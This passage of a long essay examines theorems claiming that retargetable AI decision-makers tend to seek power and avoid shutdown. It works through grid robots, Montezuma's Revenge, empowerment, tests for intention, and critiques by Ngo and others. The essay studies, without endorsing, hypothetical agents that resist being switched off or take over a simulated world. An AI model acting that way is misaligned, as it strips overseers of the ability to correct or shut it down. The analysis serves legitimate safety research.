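- **Best of k.** The agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them. With two draws from the three endings (repeats allowed), it gets the best ending with probability 5/9, the middle one with 3/9 and the worst with 1/9. It favours death only when death is worth 10, so survival wins by four orders to two.
- **Quantilizers.** A quantilizer ranks options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, weighting them by a base distribution that the designer chooses. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser.

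The general theorem also covers rules that nobody would call rational. An agent that always picked the ending whose value is closest to 7 would take the one worth 5, which is a fruit in four of the six orders.

Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. They conjecture that it also holds whenever each option in B is at least as probable under the base distribution as every option in A. Without that condition it can fail. Suppose the base distribution gives death a probability of 80% and each of two fruits 10%, and the agent picks from the top half. Even when death is worth 0, the fruits fill only 20 of the top 50 percentage points and death fills the other 30. The agent is more likely to choose death than a fruit in all six orders of the three outcomes. A designer who wanted an agent to accept shutdown could therefore choose a base distribution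 in which accepting shutdown is common.

The new theorems also strengthen the 2021 results for agents that maximise average reward. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that if going right gave an agent 500 times as many options as going left, then going right would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove this, provided the larger set of options contains 500 separate copies of the smaller one. In the eight-room example, the agent can settle in three rooms besides the off state, so avoiding the off state is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. The earlier theorem guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

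The stronger result applies to groups of off states, which the 2021 corollary could handle only one at a time. If a model has k off states and at least n × k other states where the agent could stay for ever, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit favours ending outside the off states or is a tie. If the off states outnumber the others, the same theorem gives a bound in favour of shutdown. For ratios that are not whole numbers, such as three to two, the corresponding bound is still a conjecture.

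### Training processes and trained policies

The rules so far are formulas applied to a list of options. AI developers more often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which an algorithm adjusts a policy by trial and error according to the rewards the policy collects. To apply their theorems to RL, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces.

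The training process takes a reward function and produces a policy, usually with some randomness. The policy leads to some course of events. The process is retargetable if reshuffling the reward function changes which courses of events its policies tend to bring about. Power-seeking is still defined in terms of POWER, as it was in 2021.

The robot's two-line policy contains no rewards to swap, so only the calculation that produced it is retargetable. The theorems apply to that calculation and don't determine what the resulting policy contains.

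The 2022 theorems also don't predict what any one policy will do. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override as a cost to AI systems, emphasises that the 2022 theorem covers more kinds of decision rule but still describes a tendency across a family of objectives, not a fact about any fixed agent.

### The argument from Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their ideas to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game was notoriously hard for learning algorithms because rewards are so rare. Their analysis uses proofs and other people's published scores to argue what various algorithms would do, and they did not train any agents.

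Turner and Tadepalli begin with the first move, when the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose each action has a fixed reward and a simple learning algorithm has 100 trials. It mostly repeats the best action it has found, but explores with probability ε, and at the end it commits to the action with the highest estimated reward. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 8% for ε = 0.1 and 0.6% for ε = 0.2. So the algorithm usually finds the best action, and reshuffling the rewards changes which action that is. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the algorithm is four-fold retargetable from going down to the other four actions. Their result covers learning from limited experience, though the problem is tiny.

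A tendency over actions can conflict with a tendency over outcomes. Suppose the player will die unless it goes down the ladder at the start. A process retargetable over first actions still tends to choose something other than going down, so it tends to die. A process retargetable over where the player ends up tends to go down and live. To predict which will happen, one has to know whether the reward function distinguishes between first actions or between the places where the player ends up.

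They then ask whether agents leave the first room. Suppose the reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves, because it can reach more rooms, point totals and collections of items. For most such reward functions, an agent that maximises reward therefore leaves, and the tendency is stronger the higher the ratio of screens possible by leaving to screens possible by staying. The player can also leave, come back and finish on a screen it could have reached by staying, so leaving is more common than the count of screens implies.

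A more realistic reward function gives a fixed weight to each kind of item the player holds at the end (keys, swords, torches and amulets) instead of a separate reward to every possible screen. That leaves only four weights to reshuffle. In the first room the player can get a key or nothing. By leaving, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. An agent that maximises reward is three-fold retargetable from staying to leaving.

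For learning algorithms, the result depends on how well they explore:

- **DQN.** The deep Q-network, an algorithm from 2015 that learned to play many Atari games from the screen, scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up even the first key, which it needs to open a door. If so, it never receives any reward for an item, and training goes the same way whatever the weights are. One can't retarget it out of the first room by reshuffling them. In effect it is a stubborn rule, because it can't find anything else to do.
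- **An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms.** This one can also find a sword. If it stays in the first room for the key, then the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights sends it out to get the sword.
- **Go-Explore.** This algorithm, published in 2021, remembers how to return to places it has already found and explores from there. Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably good enough at exploring to find a wide range of items, which would make it more retargetable still.

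In the second case, according to the paper, a player that explores those rooms can also finish with both the sword and a key. If every item has a positive weight, holding both is always better than holding only the key, so a true maximiser would never stay. The swap therefore matters only for an algorithm that settles for a single item.

Turner and Tadepalli exclude reward functions that give every item the same weight, because reshuffling equal weights cannot change the agent's behaviour. When all the weights are zero, for example, the agent gets no reward signal, and trained policies tend to stay in the first room.

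They infer from these examples that better training methods are generally more retargetable. People want RL algorithms that can train agents for many different tasks, and such algorithms can also steer agents towards many different outcomes. In 2022 they argued that the only reason RL agents were not yet dangerous was that the agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown. They expected sufficiently advanced training to overcome this limitation.

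The step from *Montezuma's Revenge* to training in general is the weakest part of the argument. The three algorithms differ mainly in how well they explore, and the comparison supports the claim that an algorithm can't steer an agent towards outcomes it never finds. It doesn't show that an algorithm that finds those outcomes will respond symmetrically when the rewards change. For instance, a system trained to imitate people might be very capable, but it has no reward function to reshuffle. Turner and Tadepalli call the general claim speculation.

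They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that converges to one with the tendency will show the same tendency after some finite time. Value iteration, which computes optimal policies by repeatedly improving an estimate of each state's value, would be an example. A proof would show that the tendency doesn't require training to reach the optimum.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" suggests that a highly capable real-world agent may pursue internally represented goals using its own model of the environment, and that different reward functions would train different goals into it. It compares this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. The theorems do not include any such representation; the paper offers it as a guess about why reshuffling the reward function would redirect a sophisticated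 agent.

### Cases the results do not cover

In a doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) drew the strong conclusion from this work that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most agent goals conflict with ours. Thorstad expects many objections to the 2021 theorems to apply to later theorems that build on the same model, including this one.

Turner and Tadepalli write in the 2022 paper that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which would model the world more realistically.

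Turner and Tadepalli also give three cases in which the results don't apply or are not a cause for concern. The first is an AI whose goals match human interests. People might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation, for example, though nobody yet knows how to align highly intelligent agents. The second is an AI whose decision-making isn't retargetable. The third is an AI that is retargetable over actions but not over final outcomes, which they consider less worrying but also less useful in practice.

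## What it means to seek power without representing it

Turner and Tadepalli count even a rule that picks an ending of Pac-Man at random among the decision-makers that tend to seek power, though few people would say that such a rule seeks anything. Whether an agent can seek power without representing it depends on what "seek" and "represent" mean.

### Reaching power and aiming at it

Behaviour *reaches* power if it leads to states with high POWER, whatever its cause. It is *selected for* reaching power if the system behaves this way because such behaviour brought power to its ancestors or during its training. It *aims at* power if the system internally represents having power and acts to get it. For example, someone who marries for love into a ruling family reaches power without aiming at it.

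The theorems define power-seeking only by the average POWER of the states that actions lead to. With uniform random rewards, the workshop has a POWER of 2/3 and the off state 1/2, so the robot in the hall seeks power by entering the workshop, even if it chose by tossing a coin. Turner and colleagues say an action seeks more POWER than another if its average is at least as high, so two actions with identical results each count as seeking more POWER than the other.

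The workshop's POWER also played no part in the calculation behind the robot's rule. Suppose the robot could no longer stay in the workshop and had to go straight on to the garden. The workshop would then offer one future instead of two, and its POWER would fall to 1/2, the same as the off state's. The calculation would still favour entering, with the same total of 25.2, because the garden's reward made entering worthwhile, not the option to stay.

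POWER can even include options that an agent has almost no chance of finding. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes an environment with 10 to the power of 10 billion actions, where the agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. For most distributions over rewards, going right gives at least as much POWER as going left. But an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never discover the two rare actions, so for that agent the left offers two outcomes and the right only one.

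Turner and colleagues therefore define a second measure, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal policy. With uniform random rewards, its value at the start is 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing, 3/4 for one that knows about three outcomes and 5/6 for one that knows about all five. This measure reflects what the agent can do but, like the first, is calculated by an outside observer.

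### Representing and encoding

A system represents something if it has an internal state that stands for that thing and guides the system's behaviour because it stands for that thing. A system encodes something if an outside observer could recover information about that thing from the system, whether or not the system uses that information.

The robot's two-line rule encodes facts that it doesn't represent. An observer who knows the rewards, the discount rate, and that the rule is optimal can work out that the off switch doesn't lead straight to the garden. If it did, pressing it would earn 27, which is more than 25.2. The robot can't work this out, because it has only an instruction to enter.

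*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a general procedure for this kind of recovery. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and can see how it would choose in many altered versions of its environment. The observer mixes two alterations in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's choice changes. The observer can use these proportions to calculate how causes and effects are linked in that environment. The procedure needs the agent's responses to many environments, so a single fixed rule for choosing actions would not be enough.

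### The argument and its limits

With these distinctions, one can set out the argument that power-seeking needs no concept of power:

1. The theorems' conditions concern only outcomes (together with the environment's layout, in the 2021 paper), a goal parameter, and a rule that turns the parameter into a choice.
2. A system can meet those conditions without any internal state that stands for power.
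3. When a system meets them, most settings of the parameter lead it towards the larger set of outcomes, which usually means reaching more POWER.
4. So a system can reach power under most settings without representing power.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because a system full of representations, even one that schemes for power, can meet a condition that doesn't mention representation. The premise needs an example, such as the rule that picks death only if its parameter equals 1, which just compares two numbers.

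The third premise needs the word "usually" because the action that most goals favour can lead to less POWER, as in the choice between college and trade school. The premise also assumes that the system can bring about whatever outcome it picks. Doing so might require knowing a lot about the environment, even if none of that knowledge is about power.

One example, such as the robot in the hall, is enough to show that an agent can reach power without representing it. The theorems also show that such cases are common in the right environments, where most reshuffled goals produce them.

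The argument gives no reason to think that a system without a representation of power would still reach power after its environment changed, or would find a new way to stay switched on if people blocked the old one. It also doesn't show that AI developers are likely to build such systems, which depends on how training works and which goals it produces. Nor does it show that capable systems lack a concept of power, and they might well have one.

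### Moving the shutdown square

A small grid shows how much a change in the environment matters. The grid has six squares, and a robot starts at square A. On each step it can stay where it is or move to an adjacent square, but not diagonally. Square B turns the robot off permanently. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on square C and 0 for every other step.

| Left | Middle | Right |
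|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B (shutdown) | C (reward) |
| D | E | F |

An optimiser works out the best action for each square, and the robot stores only these actions, without the reasons for them, in a lookup table: down from A, right from D, right from E, up from F, stay at C. The robot goes round the shutdown square and reaches the reward in four steps.

Now someone moves the shutdown function from B to E, and the robot keeps its table. It goes down to D, then right to E, and turns itself off. If the optimiser runs again with the new map, it produces a different table, which sends the robot through B.

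| Table | Shutdown square | Path from A | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | B | D, E, F, then stay at C | 6.56 |
| Original | E | D, then off at E | 0 |
| Recomputed | E | B, then stay at C | 8.1 |

A robot following the same table gains power on one map and loses it on the other. In the long run, with uniform random rewards, an ordinary square has a POWER of 6/7, because the robot can end up in any of the six squares. The shutdown square has a POWER of 1/2. On the new map, moving right from D leads to shutdown, so it gives the robot the least POWER of any available action, but the table still prescribes it. Whether a fixed policy reaches power therefore depends on both the policy and the environment.

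We can repeat the exercise for six goals, each with the reward on a different square. With shutdown at B, five of the six optimal tables keep the robot switched on, as expected from the theorems. After shutdown moves to E, the old tables for C, E and F steer the robot into the new shutdown square, while those for A and D still avoid it. The table for B takes the robot to a square where its next action never mattered before, so what happens then is arbitrary. If the optimiser runs again for every goal, five of the six new tables avoid shutdown.

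The theorems apply to the optimiser on each map separately, so they don't imply that a table made for one map will avoid shutdown on another.

### What adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition separates a lookup table from the optimiser that produced it. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Neither is a thermostat, since it would carry on as before if its heater started cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

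Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent by their definition, but the training process is. They see this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. They also distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from later changes, which it can't. Moving the shutdown square after the optimiser has finished is a later change. So the optimiser, not the table, steers the robot away from shutdown, together with whoever gives the optimiser the new map.

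Their method can also show whether a system wants something for its own sake. In one example, a mouse on an icy row of three squares goes left or right to look for cheese. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time. If the cheese becomes more likely to be on the left, or the mouse starts to slip more often than not, going left becomes better. But if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese.

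The same test works on the grid. If the robot received its reward on every step, wherever it was and whether or not it was on, every table would earn the same total, and an optimiser that broke ties in a fixed order would choose the same table wherever the shutdown square was. So the optimiser avoids shutdown only as a means to the reward.

Power itself fails even this weaker test. Suppose shutdown is at E and someone adds three rooms that open directly off D. D now offers far more options than B, but the optimiser still sends a robot starting at A through B to C. Its choice depends on where the reward and the shutdown square are, not on how many options the robot has. Nothing in this arrangement seeks power as such, and an observer sees a tendency towards power only by looking across many goals.

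A fixed table can pass some adaptation tests if it is large enough. Suppose the robot could see where the shutdown square was, and its table had an entry for each combination of its own position and the square's position. Thirty entries would be enough to avoid shutdown wherever the square moved. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a much larger table of this kind, in a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. The thirty-entry table would still fail if someone added a second shutdown square, because it has no entries for that case.

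### The cuckoo chick

In the grid, a program worked out why the robot should go round. Evolution can produce similar results without anything working out the reason. According to Discover Wildlife's *Imagine committing fratricide before you can walk*, chicks of some cuckoo species throw eggs and other chicks out of the nest. The cuckoo chick then gets all the food its foster parents bring. A newly hatched bird presumably has no idea of rivals or food shares, but its ancestors that behaved this way left more descendants.

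The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the reason behind such behaviour a free-floating rationale, meaning a good reason that explains why the behaviour exists although no one ever had it in mind. *The Evolution of Reasons* (Dennett, 2014) argues that reasons existed long before anything could represent them, and that natural selection finds them automatically. A blog post, *Nature's Mind* (2005), gives the example of ants that remove dead nestmates. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants are only reacting to a chemical and have no concept of death or hygiene. Dennett says that "Mother Nature" recognised the reason, by which he means that nobody did.

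Not everyone finds this way of talking helpful. *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015) suggests that the term treats a mere pattern as a thing, and a follow-up post, *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), objects that the term is redundant because it makes nothing more predictable. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) recounts a related dispute in biology, in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists of "Darwinian paranoia" for treating evolution's products as agents, while Dennett defended this as a useful way of thinking.

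The objection is partly right when the aim is to predict what an individual animal will do. If ants respond to a chemical, we would expect them to carry off a live ant that smelled of it, and reasoning from hygiene would lead to the wrong prediction. But the rationale helps explain why the behaviour spread. Natural selection would not have favoured throwing out nestmates if it had brought the chick no advantage, whereas behaviour that merely happens to lead to power was not selected for doing so.

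The cuckoo shows that selection can produce resource-grabbing behaviour without anyone understanding it. The theorems derive their tendency by counting goals, not from anything that favoured power in the past, so the cuckoo doesn't directly support them. The closer parallel in AI would be a system that repeatedly lost reward by being switched off during training and picked up a habit of avoiding the switch.

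### A planner without the concept

Now suppose the robot carries the optimiser with it, along with a map that it keeps up to date. This robot represents the shutdown square, since if someone moved the square on its internal map, the robot would go round the wrong place. But it has no internal state that represents options or power. It compares the total rewards of the routes and takes the one with the highest.

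*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to say what such a robot intends. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if it would have found some other action just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

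On the original map, the planning robot goes down from A instead of taking the direct route through B. If going through B were guaranteed to leave the robot switched on, that route would earn 8.1 instead of 0 and beat the detour's 6.56. By this test, the robot intends to stay on. Ward and colleagues conclude the same about a robot that fetches coffee and resists attempts to switch it off until it has done so. But if the guarantee were only that the robot could still reach every square except C, the direct route would still earn 0, so by the same test the robot doesn't intend to keep its options open.

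Staying on is a form of power, but it doesn't follow that the robot intends to have power. Another of their examples shows why. Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know they were the same person. What an agent intends depends on how it represents things in its own model. The planning robot's model includes a square where rewards stop, but it doesn't represent avoiding that square as a form of power.

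Whether an agent has a concept of power may matter very little for safety. The grid robot lacks strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense because its model covers only six squares. A planner with a broad and accurate model of people, money and computers could have strategic awareness without a general concept of power. It could predict that its operators would switch it off, and act to prevent that.

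Knowing that an agent has no *concept* of power is therefore much less reassuring than knowing that it has no representation of what power does. The lookup table has neither, and it fails as soon as the map changes.

### An agent that measures power

Some agents do calculate something close to power. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as how much influence an agent has on its environment, to the extent that the agent can perceive this influence. Formally, it is a channel capacity:

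empowerment(s) = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors register afterwards, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Empowerment is zero if all actions lead to the same next state, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out. A robot that is permanently off is in this situation.

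In the original grid, the robot's one-step empowerment is 0 bits when it is off. At A, C, D and F it can bring about three results, which gives 1.58 bits, and at E it can bring about four, which gives 2 bits. An agent that headed for the most empowered square would go to E and stay there, next to the shutdown square, because being able to switch itself off counts as one more option. Over four steps or more, every ordinary square scores 2.58 bits, since the robot can reach all six squares from any of them.

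This agent comes much closer than the planner to aiming at power. It has an internal number that stands for how much it can influence, and it acts to raise that number. If three new rooms open off D, it goes to D, whereas the optimiser ignored that change. Power is a final goal for this agent, so it is not an example of instrumental convergence.

Empowerment differs from POWER. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and in one of their environments its value keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even. They also give two states that always have equal empowerment, although only one lets the agent control an earlier and a later outcome independently. They suggest that considering whole sequences of states might fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based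 Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that does so.

What the number measures also depends on the agent's sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor that picks out the part of the future an agent tries to control. If the sensor covered only the position of the agent's own arm, the number would measure the agent's control over its arm.

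An agent can calculate empowerment without pursuing power. The maximum in the formula involves a way of choosing actions, but only to score a state, and *Empowerment* notes that an empowerment-driven agent acts differently. An agent can also calculate someone else's empowerment. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that minimised a human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. So an agent can represent power and use that representation to leave people with more power.

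### Testing for intention from outside

Researchers often can't inspect a real AI system's internal model, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour alone. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy once that outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to agents that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin alone was not its reason for running there. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, did change course for the coin, so it counts as having intended to get it.

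The behavioural test can mislead. In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, or the new wording may have shifted its behaviour from helpful to harmless.

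The behavioural and internal definitions provably agree if the agent responds optimally to every possible change in its environment and departs from its default policy only when doing so earns strictly more. The thirty-entry table is far from meeting these conditions. It would pass a test that moved the shutdown square but fail one that added another, so a researcher who tried only the first test would wrongly credit it with a general intention to stay on. *Robust agents learn causal world models* shows that an agent that did respond optimally to every change would encode a causal model of its environment. The wider the range of changes under which an agent keeps avoiding shutdown, the more its behaviour must reflect what shutdown does.

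## Whether the theorems assume knowledge of the environment

The robot in the hall can avoid its off switch without a model of its environment, but the optimiser that produced its rule used a complete one. Nobody has a complete model of the real world, or enough computing power to work out the best action in every situation. Richard Ngo raised this problem in an online forum discussion with Turner, arguing that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study for predicting how real agents will behave.

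### Ngo's objection

Ngo asked what the optimal policy for a human being would be. If the aim is reproductive success, the best arrangement of neurons would probably include huge amounts of information from birth. That ideal has no bearing on how people actually behave, or on how to change that behavior.

According to Ngo, the optimal policy in an environment anything like the real one is absurdly complex, and finding it takes infinite computation. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. This is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no table could have an entry for each state.

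Ngo also thought that an optimal policy and a skilled one are different kinds of thing. A table of optimal actions is a "cheat sheet" that resembles skill only in very simple cases. Ngo took the same view of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. AIXI does brute-force search, which looks like intelligence only in the infinite limit. We also don't need to know the optimum to make useful predictions. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, wouldn't take over the world.

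Ngo compared all this to Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined that would talk like an intelligent person but only look up its replies in a table. Block used it to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Ngo objected that Blockhead is too unrealistic to teach us much about intelligence. If a person could make any of 100 remarks at each turn, a table for conversations of 20 turns would need 10^40 entries. Ngo thought that people in AI safety often rely on abstractions that are just as unrealistic.

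Someone also has to write Blockhead's table, and they have to know which replies are sensible. Block concluded that the only intelligence Blockhead showed was its programmers'. A policy can likewise be optimal without containing any knowledge of the world, but only because whatever computed it had that knowledge.

### Turner's replies

Turner compared the theorems to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, where one solves the simple case and then asks which differences from real cows matter. Turner thought optimal agents were a sensible place to begin because they are easier to reason about than nearly optimal ones. Ngo replied that some simplifications end up describing a different phenomenon. If a modeller could make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight, the model might seem to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but it would actually imply that the cow would swallow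 the hill.

Turner also pointed out that people train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He argued that if a design would be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice, its designers should have a good explanation of why. Ngo answered that almost none of these proofs apply to neural networks. The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for each state, and Turner agreed that nobody uses those algorithms for serious applications.

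Turner's best argument was that knowing what is optimal helps rule out some behavior. Turner couldn't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but could confidently predict that Kasparov would not allow checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that a course of action is worse than some alternative, a much more capable agent should see it too. Turner also gave an example where optimal behavior is a poor guide to what real agents will do. If some long, convoluted series of actions would make an agent a god, nearly every optimal agent would carry it out at once, but we shouldn't expect a real agent to find it. Shutdown is different because, for most goals, people can usually think of something better than being off, and a superintelligence presumably could too.

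This argument doesn't need infinite computation, because the agent only has to find one option that is better than shutdown, which may be easy. But the agent does have to know what shutdown does and what else it could achieve. So the argument links the theorems to real agents by assuming that those agents understand their situation at least as well as we do. It doesn't show that an agent without such understanding would avoid shutdown.

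In the same discussion, Turner suggested replacing optimal policies with the output of a particular algorithm and measuring how well that algorithm does on average across reward functions. This drops the assumption of optimality, but the algorithm still takes a full model of the environment as an input.

Turner later conceded Ngo's main point in a note added to the discussion, writing that Ngo had been "very right" to call thinking about optimal policies misguided and that not listening had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about an agent's internal goals, defined over the concepts it plans with, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. On this reading, the theorems apply most naturally to agents that represent the world.

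### Where the knowledge enters

The 2021 theorems compare lists of what an agent could do from each state, which are derived from the transition probabilities. The proofs don't address how an agent would find the best item on its list, so in principle a policy could be optimal by luck. The six-square grid, with its shutdown square in the top middle, has 324 possible lookup tables, only one of which is optimal from every square. In larger worlds, luck soon becomes an unrealistic explanation, and whatever produces the policy needs information about what actions do.

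The 2022 theorems cover agents that choose badly or at random, but their random chooser still knows a great deal about its environment. In the analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it picks a screen at random from all those the player could be looking at after 1,000 steps, then chooses a policy that gets there. To do this, it has to know which screens it can reach and how to get to each one.

Turner and Tadepalli's maximiser needs at least as much knowledge of the environment. They say one could find the best screen by searching every sequence of actions. With five actions and 1,000 steps, there are 5^1000 sequences, or about 10^699. They acknowledge that nobody does this in practice and that people use reinforcement learning instead.

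A learning algorithm gets its knowledge of the environment from exploration. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward function that gives 1 for the starting state of a game and 0 for every other state. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If the reward of 1 is moved to the state in which the player has beaten the game, the algorithm has to learn how to beat the game to be retargetable in this way, and most algorithms in 2022 couldn't.

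| Decision procedure | Knowledge it depends on | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy (2021) | Every transition probability | The model of the environment |
| Random choice of final screen (2022) | Which screens are reachable, and a policy that reaches each one | The definition of the procedure |
| Best final screen (2022) | The same, plus each screen's reward | Exhaustive search of the game |
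| Learning by trial and error (2022) | The results of actions already tried | Exploration |

The knowledge also has to be correct. Suppose the robot in the hall plans with a faulty map, on which the off switch opens a door to three more rooms. On this map, the robot could settle in any of five places, three of them beyond the switch. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, and every place has a different reward, then three fifths of the versions of any goal lead it to press the switch. The theorems still apply, but to the map rather than the real hall, so the tendency leads towards real power only if the map is accurate in the relevant respects.

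### What counts as a state

A modeller makes some assumptions when deciding what the states are, before anyone computes a policy. In the online dispute over the 2021 theorems, a critic proposed a chatbot whose only action at each step is to produce text, which then appears somewhere in a simulated Earth. The critic thought an optimal chatbot might well try to take over that world, for example by hacking computers so that customers' payments kept arriving.

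Turner replied that the answer depends on how the states are defined. If each sequence of texts leads to its own state, the state graph is a tree in which every branch divides in the same way. Every state then has the same POWER, and for any goal that favours one branch, a reshuffled version of that goal favours another. Nothing that happens on the simulated Earth changes how much text the agent can produce, so most goals over such states give the agent no particular reason to take over.

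The critic objected that one can turn any environment into such a tree. Suppose most goals in some world favour avoiding shutdown, and we add a log that records each of the agent's actions but affects nothing else. Two situations that used to count as the same state now differ in their logs, and most goals no longer favour avoiding shutdown.

We can check this with the robot. In an MDP, the agent takes an action in every state, even when it is off and its actions do nothing. Suppose the robot always has two buttons. In the hall, one switches it off and the other opens the workshop door. After three steps there are eight possible logs, and four of them begin with switching off. If goals can assign any value to any log, switching off is best for exactly as many goals as entering the workshop. If goals depend only on the robot's final state (off, workshop or garden), then for most goals the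 best one is the workshop or the garden.

Turner agreed that one can do this, but added that the original goals still favour avoiding shutdown in the enlarged world, because they don't depend on the log. The tendency disappears only for goals that can depend on every detail of the agent's past actions. The choice of states therefore determines which differences a goal can depend on, and the theorems take this choice as given. For a trained agent, it would depend on how the agent divides up the world, which is one reason Turner's later reading refers to the concepts an agent plans with.

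### The good regulator theorem

All this knowledge could still be outside the agent, in its designers or its training. Whether a competent agent must have some of it is an old question. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator keeps something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with temperature. If they were right, any agent that reliably kept itself switched on would have to model its environment.

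According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no chance. Conant and Ashby then interpret that policy as a model. But a policy that always takes the same action is also deterministic. If a room loses heat at a steady rate, a heater stuck on the right setting will regulate its temperature perfectly, and few people would say the heater has a model of the room.

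*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that the good regulator theorem's original definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that its proof doesn't clearly support the headline claim. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. They also note that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

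Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, but they change what "model" means. They describe an agent and its environment as two coupled systems, and specify which combinations of their states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that the two systems never leave once they are in it. An observer can treat the internal states of any good regulator as beliefs about the environment, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent's sensors receive new input.

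The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, so it applies to an agent keeping itself switched on. The grid robot with a fixed table is a good regulator in this sense, as long as nobody moves the shutdown square. Its only internal state is its latest sensor reading, which an observer can treat as a belief about which square the robot is on. The robot needs no belief about what would happen if it stepped onto the shutdown square.

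Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer attributes the beliefs, and that another observer might attribute different ones. They also acknowledge that the model can be trivial. The stuck heater's model would be trivial because its single internal state could only stand for a single belief. Allowing trivial models is how they reconcile their theorem with agents that seem to have no model. So we can't infer from the theorem whether an agent that avoids shutdown knows anything about shutdown.

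### Recovering a map from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring more of the agent. A regulator has one job, but their agent takes a goal as an input, chooses its actions accordingly, and must be competent at many different goals.

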